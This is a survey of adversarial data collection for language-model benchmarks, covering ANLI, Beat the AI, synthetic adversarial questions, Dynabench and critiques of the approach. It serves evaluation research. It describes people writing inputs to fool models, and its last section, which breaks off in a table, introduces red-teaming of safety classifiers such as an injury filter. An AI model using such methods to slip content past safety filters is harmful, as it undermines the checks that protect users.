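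Numerical reasoning, often about dates and ages, mattered in 40.8% of the round 1 examples, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The change of sources explains the drop in round 3 better than retraining does, because the share was still 39.7% among that round's Wikipedia examples and only 3.5% among its fiction examples. Judging by the stress test, the model had become better at numbers, but they still featured in a similar share of the successful attacks on Wikipedia passages.

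Reasoning that goes beyond the text, such as knowing that lampposts don't move, was the most common category in every round, at 58% to 64%. Basic inferences, including negation and comparison, grew from 31.4% to 50.2% over the three rounds. Williams and colleagues found that reference was the hardest category across a range of models. It requires working out which expressions refer to the same person, thing or event. The RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on reference examples and 0.52 on numerical ones.

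### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Much larger models initially struggled with ANLI too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and learned tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Its smaller versions scored about 33%, the level of guessing. On round 3, the full model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best published result. It did worse on round 2, where *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) lists its scores as 33.9% to 35.4%. That paper's own model was three times as large and reached at most 39.7%.

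By 2024, the largest models had clearly overtaken the old fine-tuned ones. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None exceeded 70% on round 3, although the best models reached 80% to 90% on some other NLI datasets. That round is still difficult for small models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six with up to 30 billion parameters, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 66.8 with 24 examples in its prompt. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels and isn't directly comparable with accuracy.

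The newest comparison comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They also removed all the nouns from the test items, to see how much of each score survived without words that a reader would normally need. Their measure is

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on altered items and c is the score from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72. It had kept 72% of its advantage over guessing.

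| Model | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy, average of three rounds | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned for NLI | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63 | 29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43 | 38 |

Grok 4.7 is the only one of these that reasoned before answering, and its scores come from just 400 items per task. GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in the comparison, dates from 2024, so current models can probably score higher than 77.9%. Fine-tuning might also raise the scores, since the large models, unlike RoBERTa, weren't trained specifically for the task.

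ANLI has left models room for improvement for longer than SNLI and MNLI did. RoBERTa already scored above 90% on both in 2019, and seven years later much stronger models still miss more than a fifth of ANLI's items. This is partly because ANLI's creators selected items that models got wrong, but the noun experiment suggests that ANLI also leaves models fewer shortcuts. Most models keep at least twice as much of their advantage on MNLI as on ANLI when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same contrast in 316 new items that no model could have seen. All eight large models kept more of their advantage on items written in MNLI's style than on items written without its usual clues.

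Some of ANLI's remaining difficulty comes from debatable labels. In one example, the context states that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The official label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". A logician would call it entailment, as the model did. Other labels are outdated. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, is "both 41 years old and 15 years old" was true in 2019. By 2026 the films were 48 and 22, but the official label is still entailment.

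It's unclear how much such cases limit the attainable score. Williams and colleagues' expert disagreed with the label on about 3% of development examples and found roughly another 3% ambiguous, so a model that got all of those wrong and the rest right would score about 94%. Ordinary raters disagree more often. According to figures collected in *NOPE* (2021), they were unanimous on 41.6% of ANLI pairs, compared with about 58% for SNLI and MNLI, and an individual's label matched the majority 81.7% of the time. These figures probably overstate the disagreement left in the test, because 13% of the ANLI pairs had no majority label and Nie and colleagues discarded pairs without agreement.

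Madaan and colleagues examined 40 errors by the largest Llama model on MNLI and found at least some ambiguity in every one. They could compare the model's answers with 100 human labels per item, but those labels don't cover ANLI. Without similar data, it is unclear whether the errors behind an ANLI score in the high seventies are mostly faulty inference or include a substantial share of reasonable disagreement.

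## Beat the AI: how the model being fooled shapes the questions

The rounds of Adversarial NLI changed several things at once, so they can't show how much the model alone affects what people write. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect for extractive question answering in *Beat the AI* (2020). They gave online workers the same instructions and had them write questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD to fool three models of increasing strength. On SQuAD's ordinary questions, BiDAF scored 77.5 F1, BERT-Large 90.3 and RoBERTa-Large 93.6.

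A worker read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then gave its own answer, and the interface calculated the F1 overlap between the two answers. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the worker tried again. Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. Bartolo and colleagues kept only those questions, 12,000 for each of the three models. The three sets together are called AdversarialQA.

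*Beat the AI* used a low threshold for word overlap (F1) so that a model answering "New York City" instead of "New York" would not count as fooled. But word overlap can't distinguish a harmless difference from one that changes the meaning. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe a contest that used the same threshold. They asked what Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model selected only "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". If articles are ignored, F1 is 0.8, the same as for the two versions of New York. The interface wrongly credited the model on 10 of their 100 questions. *Beat the AI* probably missed some real errors in the same way.

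### How the questions changed

| | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task (up to five successes) | 552 seconds | 722 seconds | 686 seconds |
| Questions that another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

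The fooling rates in the first row are unconfirmed, because only the interface checked whether an attempt had succeeded. Dividing the task times by five gives a minimum average time per success of 110 seconds for BiDAF, 144 for BERT and 137 for RoBERTa. The true averages are higher, since some tasks ended with fewer than five successes.

Bartolo and colleagues also examined 100 questions from each set. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. One adversarial question asked which musician appeared in the film *Stormy Monday*. The passage listed Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean without giving their professions, so the reader had to know that Sting is a musician. Questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the model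 got stronger.

Some changes reflected the weaknesses of a particular model. Comparison questions, such as which of two people was elected earlier, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. The workers seem to have noticed that BiDAF was much worse than the other two at comparisons.

People also found the later questions harder, so workers may have beaten the stronger models partly by writing worse questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa's scores fell further than people's. Even after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, it scored 4 points below people on the questions written against BiDAF, 12 points below on those written against BERT, and 21 points below on those written against itself.

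### Training on one model's failures

Bartolo and colleagues selected the questions that beat each model, so each model's exact match score on its own set was zero. When they retrained the models on the same SQuAD questions from a different random starting point, BERT's F1 on the questions written against it rose from 5.3 to 29.4, and RoBERTa's rose from 5.9 to 26.7. To show that training on a model's failures helped, a developer therefore has to beat the score from retraining without them, rather than zero.

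The next experiment trained models on questions gathered against one model and tested them on questions gathered against another. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
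| 10,000 against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD (87,599) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD, plus 10,000 against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| All of SQuAD, plus all three adversarial sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BiDAF, an older and weaker model, raised its score on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on RoBERTa's own failures raised the score only slightly more. An adversarial dataset can thus remain good training data after the model it targeted is obsolete.

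Training on adversarial questions alone made RoBERTa worse at ordinary ones, and the loss grew from 2.8 points to 10.7 as the model in the loop got stronger. This is probably because workers facing stronger models wrote questions less like those in SQuAD, which gave RoBERTa less practice at questions with plainly stated answers. BiDAF lost far more, falling from 54.3 F1 to about 20, and it barely learned to answer the adversarial questions either.

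Adding the adversarial questions to all of SQuAD removed the loss, though this comparison also gave the model many more ordinary questions. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment with training sets of equal size. A model trained on 2,000 adversarial questions scored 85.0 on SQuAD, and one trained on 2,000 new standard questions scored 85.7. After the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set, the model trained on adversarial questions scored slightly higher, at 89.3 against 88.9.

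*Beat the AI* also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google rather than written to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Training instead on the questions written against BiDAF raised its score to 66.9, while training on those written against RoBERTa itself lowered it slightly, to 61.6. On DROP, another question-answering dataset, all three adversarial sets improved RoBERTa's score by at least 11 points. This is weaker evidence of general improvement, because DROP was also built with BiDAF in the loop and 60% of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues examined were comparisons. The SQuAD questions had also been written years earlier by different workers, a difference that a later randomised experiment removed.

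### Is the test unfair to its target?

The ranking of the fully trained BERT and RoBERTa models depended on which one the questions were written against. BERT beat RoBERTa by 1.5 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, and RoBERTa beat BERT by 2.9 points on those written against BERT.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, mainly with AFLite, the algorithm that filters out easy examples. Using a filter instead of human writers let them try 18 models as the adversary. They chose four existing datasets, two for NLI and two of multiple-choice commonsense questions. For each adversary, they ran the filter on that model's internal representations of the text, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

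Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually fell several places, and it never rose.

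Some of this instability is unsurprising, because a few items can change the ranking once every model scores between 35% and 45%. A more serious problem is that the strongest adversaries also left behind the items that human labelers had disagreed on most. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI and AdversarialQA, because asking people to write new examples differs from filtering existing ones. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models trained on SNLI and MNLI scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the model those rounds had targeted, scored well below chance. Stronger models still tended to do better overall. Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about human-written tests because only two of the targeted models were available for comparison. *What's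 the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises the related concern that adding many adversarial examples may give rare events too much weight.

One remedy is to put several models in the loop. The random restarts in *Beat the AI* support using several copies of one model, as in rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI. But ANLI's copies were all RoBERTa models, which may be why RoBERTa still did so badly. Mixing model designs should spread the disadvantage more evenly. Kiela and colleagues argue that such a mix can also stand in for future models if its members are reasonably good at the task. Phang and colleagues point out that combining adversaries would cost more and would not resolve the disputed labels.

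### Hard for models, fair to people

Another remedy is to measure afterwards whether a question is harder for models in general than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a score for this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each question together. The chance of a correct answer is

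p = σ(γ(β − θ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled answerers from unskilled ones. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. For a vague question, γ is close to zero and skill makes little difference. The score of a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

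Here μ is a skilled person's estimated chance of success minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people, which may indicate ambiguity. κ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with γ. A positive score means people have the advantage.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. They had created one of the datasets, AdvQA, with expert trivia writers, who saw live answers from small language models as they wrote.

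| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

For AdvQA, the averages give 0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93, or about 0.30. The reported score differs slightly because it averages the scores of individual questions. One AdvQA question asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". A human answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". On a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film, GPT-4 answered correctly and the human didn't.

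TrickMe had the highest score when the comparison included only models from 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models were added. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least, and its questions remained hard for models much stronger than the ones its writers had tried to fool. This is some evidence that adversarial questions capture more than the quirks of the model they target, although the strongest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

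AdvScore itself depends on who answers the questions. AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's came from online workers, so the gap between the two datasets partly reflects who took the test. The penalty for ambiguity is also mild, reducing the size of a score by at most a tenth at the values in the table.

### Synthetic adversarial questions

Human attackers are expensive. AdversarialQA cost about $27,000, including training and checking the workers. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to extend such a dataset automatically. One model picks out likely answers in a passage, and a second, BART, writes a question for each. BART was trained on a mix of SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions, so it imitated human attacks rather than searching for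 new failures the way later automated methods do.

Many of the synthetic questions didn't match their intended answers, so the researchers had six question-answering models answer each one. They kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed on an answer, the researchers made it the new label. They discarded the remaining questions. They then trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 synthetic questions, followed by the human-written ones. Its F1 on the questions from *Beat the AI* that had fooled RoBERTa rose from 53.1 to 58.0.

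They also tested the retrained models against new attackers, randomly assigning each of 135 online workers to one of four models. An expert checked every apparent success.

| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Fooling rate, averaged over workers |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 58.0 | 8.8% |
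| The same, plus 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Scores on the existing adversarial test were a poor predictor of how often workers fooled the model. Adding AdversarialQA doubled the test score but lowered the fooling rate by only 3 points, while adding the synthetic questions raised the test score by 5 points and halved the fooling rate. With 30 to 40 workers per model, some of the differences may be due to chance, but a developer who relied on the existing test would have misjudged which step did more to make the model harder to fool.

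The synthetic questions also improved scores on nine of the twelve datasets in MRQA, a collection covering sources such as news and biomedical text, with gains of up to 8.8 F1. The researchers describe the drops on the other three as insignificant, but the model trained on the most synthetic data lost 5.3 points on TriviaQA.

The 8.8% fooling rate was for online workers who spent about two minutes on each question. Romero Diaz and colleagues entered a 2022 contest that used a model from the same research, and their team of three fooled it with 45 of 100 questions. A larger team of linguists and computer scientists did better, reporting in *longhorns at DADC 2022* that the model's error rate was 62% (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). Both figures are from before the organisers checked the results. This larger team spent five to ten minutes on a passage and skipped unpromising ones.

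One of their passages described wide debris belts around stars, with radii of over 50 astronomical units, and narrow ones, with radii of 20 to 30 and "relatively sharp boundaries". They asked about a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 and relatively sharp boundaries. The model answered "narrow belts", apparently because the phrase about boundaries matched. A planted distraction could still mislead it, much as one could mislead BiDAF in 2017.

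### Suggestions for human writers

*Models in the Loop* combined the two approaches by giving workers a question generator called a Generative Annotation Assistant. Workers could accept a suggested question, edit it or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggested an answer. The researchers compared twenty set-ups and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. The model to be fooled was ELECTRA, a stronger relative of BERT, trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and synthetic questions.

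| Set-up | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Time per confirmed success | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Average F1 on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to fool, no assistant | 57.2 seconds | 0.63% | 11,537 seconds | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Model to fool, no assistant | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Model to fool, assistant offers its likeliest questions | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 988 seconds | 30.7 | 55.9 |
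| Model to fool, assistant offers questions the model gets wrong | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The last two columns give the scores of new models trained on each set of questions. Both assistants in the table were trained on AdversarialQA and also suggested answers. The first assistant cut the time per question by 37%, and the second raised the fooling rate fivefold. A confirmed success took about 11 minutes with the second assistant, versus 81 minutes without an assistant.

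Bartolo and colleagues emphasise that the assisted questions also produced better models. This is true on the hardest adversarial tests, but on MRQA all fifteen set-ups that combined an assistant with a model to fool did worse than the one without an assistant. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to every training set narrowed the gap, but only two of the fifteen then did better. The assistants may have led workers to use familiar kinds of attack, reducing the variety that helps a model with text from other sources.

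## Dynabench: a public platform for fooling models

ANLI and AdversarialQA each came from one team, which stopped collecting examples once its dataset was complete. Kiela and colleagues wanted people to keep trying to fool models, so they built Dynabench, a website where anyone could take part. It opened in September 2020 with backing from Facebook, now Meta.

According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), fixed tests were becoming obsolete faster. Models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Yet people could still find simple sentences that the top-scoring models got wrong.

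Kiela and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed test with a series of rounds in which people try to fool the best current models. The share of attempts that fooled a model would measure its quality, and developers could use the examples to test and train later models. Meta AI compared this to an oral exam, which is much harder to pass by memorising facts than a written one because the examiner can ask unexpected questions.

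Meta AI also claimed that the process "cannot saturate", meaning that models can't reach the top score and make the test useless. This is too strong, because each round's dataset becomes a fixed test once it is published, and it can saturate like any other. A new round also takes money and people who can still find errors.

### What an attacker sees

On the sentiment page, an attacker chose a label and tried to write a sentence that other people would give that label but the model would not. Meta AI's example was a restaurant review that called the tacos "to die for" and added, "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!" The review is positive, but a model may treat "die" and "stinks" as signs of a complaint.

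The page showed the model's probabilities almost at once. The attacker could also see which words had influenced the prediction most, similar to the saliency map the cardiologist in the Gradio pilot had asked for. Dynabench calculated this with integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up each word's effect on the output. The attacker could then explain why the label was right and why the model might have erred, and other people checked the example.

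Volunteers could use the website directly, and the researchers running a task could connect it to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to become essential, because online workers had fooled the models in ANLI's later rounds less than one time in ten. A team of linguists and computer scientists reported a 62% error rate in the 2022 question-answering contest, which fits this expectation.

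### Four tasks and their error rates

| Task | What attackers wrote | Examples | Validated model error rate (vMER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (NLI) | A hypothesis about a passage, like the one about the goose on the rugby field | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Extractive question answering | A question with its answer marked in a passage, like the one about Sting | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | A positive, negative or neutral sentence, like the taco review | 19,975 | 35.00% |
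| Hate speech detection | A statement that either did or did not attack a protected group | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The first two tasks started with data from ANLI and *Beat the AI*. For a new NLI round, Kiela and colleagues put two models with different designs in the loop so that the examples would depend less on the quirks of either one. The hate speech team hired and trained its own analysts, who sometimes changed a few words to reverse the correct label, for instance by replacing the name of a group with that of a food.

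The table doesn't show that hate speech was the hardest task, because the models, interfaces and rules for what counted as an error differed between tasks. Trained analysts may also have been better attackers than online workers.

The rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of examples beside them. ANLI's three rounds contain 169,265 of the 170,294 NLI examples, and ANLI's own fooling rates imply about 16,000 confirmed errors. Even if every remaining example had fooled the model, the overall rate would be about 10%, not 33%. The sentiment count exactly matches the size of one round of DynaSent, the dataset behind that task, but the DynaSent paper reports a fooling rate of about 19%, not 35%. The Dynabench rates may cover only part of each dataset, but either way they are a poor basis for judging how often the models failed.

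### Editing a real sentence

Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) also tested how to get more natural examples from attackers when they built the sentiment dataset *DynaSent*. For its first round, they collected sentences from Yelp reviews instead of asking people to write them, favoring sentences from one-star reviews that their model labeled positive and from five-star reviews that it labeled negative. Since a bad review can contain a kind sentence, five workers labeled each sentence. The model's label differed from a clear majority label on 47% of the sentences.

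The second round took place on Dynabench, against a model that had also been trained on data from the first round. In a pilot, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others received a real review sentence that they could edit. The edited sentences were longer and used a wider vocabulary, which made them more like the Yelp sentences. Workers without a starting sentence tended to reuse a trick that had worked. Dozens of their examples reported somebody else's opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

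Potts and colleagues therefore gave everybody a sentence to edit for the rest of the round. One result was "This concept is really cool in name only." The model labeled it positive, and three of the five checkers labeled it negative. The pilot is good evidence that editing makes the examples more varied and more natural. But they did not train separate models on the two kinds of sentence, so the pilot doesn't show that editing produces better training data.

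They did measure the effect of adding the first round to the training data. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three labels.

| Test | Original model | Model trained with round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
| Film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| Round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 |

The two scores of 33.3 are no better than guessing, because Potts and colleagues chose each round's test so that the model it targeted would score at that level. The new model did much better than the earlier one on sentences like those in round 1, but worse on ordinary Yelp and Amazon reviews.

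Changes other than the new data probably contributed to the loss. Potts and colleagues had also cut the Yelp training data from 650,000 reviews to 90,000 and the Amazon data from 3 million to 400,000. The meaning of "neutral" had changed too. In the older data, the label came from three-star ratings, which often mean that a customer liked some things and disliked others. DynaSent uses it for sentences that express no sentiment. When workers relabeled part of the film-review dataset under the new definition, they kept the neutral label on fewer than one in five of the sentences that had it. Some of the new model's apparent errors on the older tests may therefore come from the change in definition.

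The same problem affected how they could repair the model. Fine-tuning the original sentiment model on the round 1 data gave poor results, mostly on neutral sentences, so they started again from RoBERTa, a general language model, and trained it on all the data together.

### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues anticipated most of the criticisms. They accepted that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural text, and recommended mixing it with ordinary data, preferably from natural sources. They also argued that worst cases matter because a system in a critical role has to handle difficult inputs as well as typical ones. This is a reason to collect adversarial data, but users may never encounter the worst cases that attackers find. MLCommons, the consortium that later took over Dynabench, likewise said that adversarial data often consists of unusual corner cases and that developers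 should combine it with real-world examples.

Another worry was that each new model would forget how to handle old attacks, so the same weaknesses would keep returning. Besides testing on every past round, Kiela and colleagues relied on attackers to remove any bias eventually by exploiting it. This assumes that somebody notices the bias, retraining fixes it and later retraining doesn't bring it back. Keeping the old tests would show that a weakness had returned, but wouldn't stop it from returning.

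They could not fully account for future models, which cannot be used in the loop until they exist. The best substitute they could suggest was a mixture of current model designs.

Changing the test every round also makes progress harder to measure. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that the yearly machine-translation contest WMT had changed its tests for years, and researchers had learned not to compare a score from 2014 with one from 2016. That makes a changing test tolerable, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether a new model is better than an old one.

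For models that generate free text, such as summaries, Dynabench's creators suggested either asking the attacker whether an output was good enough or having the model choose between a good text and several tempting bad ones. Choosing makes errors easy to count, but a model that can recognise a good summary may still write a bad one.

The final objection was cost. Creating and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, compared with about $1.00 for ANLI. If the ANLI figure is an average over all attempts, including those that didn't fool the model, each confirmed error cost roughly $10. Kiela and colleagues argued that a harder dataset might justify the extra cost by staying useful for longer. ANLI has outlasted SNLI and MNLI as a test.

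Later, Kiela (2022), in *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, argued that a model that suggests questions to attackers can lower the cost to that of standard data, and concluded that such assistants also improve data quality. The second claim fits the results on the hardest adversarial tests, but on MRQA the assisted questions were less useful than those workers wrote unaided against a model.

Kiela and colleagues considered a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation. They were less certain that the resulting data was also better for training in general, and called for much more research on the question.

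### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard tests had stopped working but thought adversarial collection was the wrong fix. In their view, a good test should cover the full range of skills the task needs, have reliable labels, detect any meaningful difference between models, and discourage harmful social bias. Choosing examples that a model gets wrong makes the test harder without ensuring these qualities.

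It can even make the coverage worse. If a model already handles negation well, few of its errors will involve negation, so a test made of those errors may hardly measure that skill. A later model could then lose the ability to handle negation without scoring lower on the test.

Bowman and Dahl also warned that a model can score higher on such a test by being different from the model used to build it, without being better. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with no errors in common. On a test made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, though they are equally good. This happened in DynaSent. The original sentiment model scored 56.8 on the round 2 test and its replacement scored 33.3, but Potts and colleagues had chosen the test sentences so that the replacement would do no better than guessing.

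This criticism applies more to Dynabench's published datasets than to the live contest. Bowman and Dahl themselves thought that adversarial competitions could be useful if people attacked several systems and the organisers compared how hard each one was to fool. Each model would then face attacks on its own weaknesses. A fair comparison needs equally skilled attackers, which is why Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to models when they tested synthetic training questions. Comparisons of fooling rates between successive Dynabench rounds lack that safeguard.

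For regular use, Bowman and Dahl preferred fixed tests with better examples and more careful labels. They estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

Such a large test may be necessary because small differences between good models are hard to detect. When two models answer separate random samples of questions, the number of questions needed is roughly proportional to

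p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the models' accuracy and d is the difference to detect. For an improvement from 80% to 81%, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 1,600. For an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the errors, it gives 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.001² = 19,600, about 12 times as much. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at about 100 times, which is what the change in d² would give on its own. Either way, a test that current models find difficult can be much smaller, and adversarial collection is one way to make a test difficult.

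Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025, combines a fixed test with screening against current models. Its organisers tried submitted questions on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Because the questions then stay the same, researchers can compare models from different years, which is difficult with Dynabench's changing rounds. But the screening put the models used for it at a disadvantage, so part of any later improvement may come from new models making different errors, as RoBERTa did when Bartolo and colleagues retrained it from another starting point.

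Screening can also raise the share of faulty questions, because a model's correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, the screen leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, so the remaining questions need especially careful checking. Tests that weren't screened this way also have serious faults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42% of GSM8K, both mathematics tests.

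### From fooling models to hosting tests

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extension to the platform that offered a better way to compare models over time. Developers uploaded the model itself instead of reporting its scores, so Dynabench could run old models on each new round of data, giving every model the same computing resources. This solves the problem of comparison for any model whose developer is willing to upload it.

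Dynaboard ranked models by a Dynascore, which combined a task's main performance measure with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Performance got half the weight by default, but users could change the weights. The fairness test replaced words such as "he" with "they", or "James" with "Jamal", and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The robustness test did the same with typing errors and small changes of wording.

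Such a measure can reward a model for ignoring its input. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), the next paper about the platform, includes a leaderboard with a dummy system that answered every question by returning the whole passage. Its F1 was only 5.99, but its fairness score of 95.97 was the highest of the ten systems listed. It still ranked last on the Dynascore, with 17.07 points against the leader's 49.74. Ma and colleagues had admitted that their fairness measure was imperfect and might give people a false sense of fairness, but they preferred it to having none.

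Before Dynatask, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Dynatask let a researcher with an approved proposal describe the inputs, outputs and scoring rules in a short file, then generated the pages for attackers and checkers. Thrush and colleagues report that by 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks and 559,229 examples, and that 5,595 online workers had taken part.

In some of the new tasks, people still tried to fool models, for example with questions about pictures. Others had a different purpose. A translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the platform's model uploads and leaderboard but collected no data there. In an image-labeling contest, participants submitted training data instead of attacks, and the platform trained models on it and tested them.

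Meta later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, which is best known for tests of computer hardware. MLCommons then combined it with DataPerf, a project that runs contests for improving datasets, in a single working group. The platform has also hosted research with aims other than fooling models. MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM* describes a study of 1,500 people in 38 countries who talked with 21 language models and recorded which answers they preferred. Dynabench hosted all 8,011 conversations.

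In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still presented Dynabench as the working group's platform. The group planned to add three tasks a year, including a major one on a subject such as safety. Meta AI had described Dynabench five years earlier as a process that could continue indefinitely, but the group's goals still included finding a sustainable way to fund the research.

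## Safety classifiers trained on the messages that fooled them

People who want to post abuse already look for wording that gets past filters for harmful content, so messages written by people paid to fool a filter during development may resemble what it will face after release. Adversarial questions written for a question-answering system may look less like ordinary ones, because most of its users have no reason to trick it.

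Three teams attacked and retrained safety classifiers over several rounds. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, worked on offensive messages in conversation. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, collected the hate speech data that appeared on Dynabench. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to build a filter that would almost never let a description of an injury into a story.

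| | Offensive messages (Dinan and colleagues) | Hate speech (Vidgen and colleagues) | Injuries in stories (Ziegler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Online workers | 20 trained annotators | Contractors, later with editing tools |
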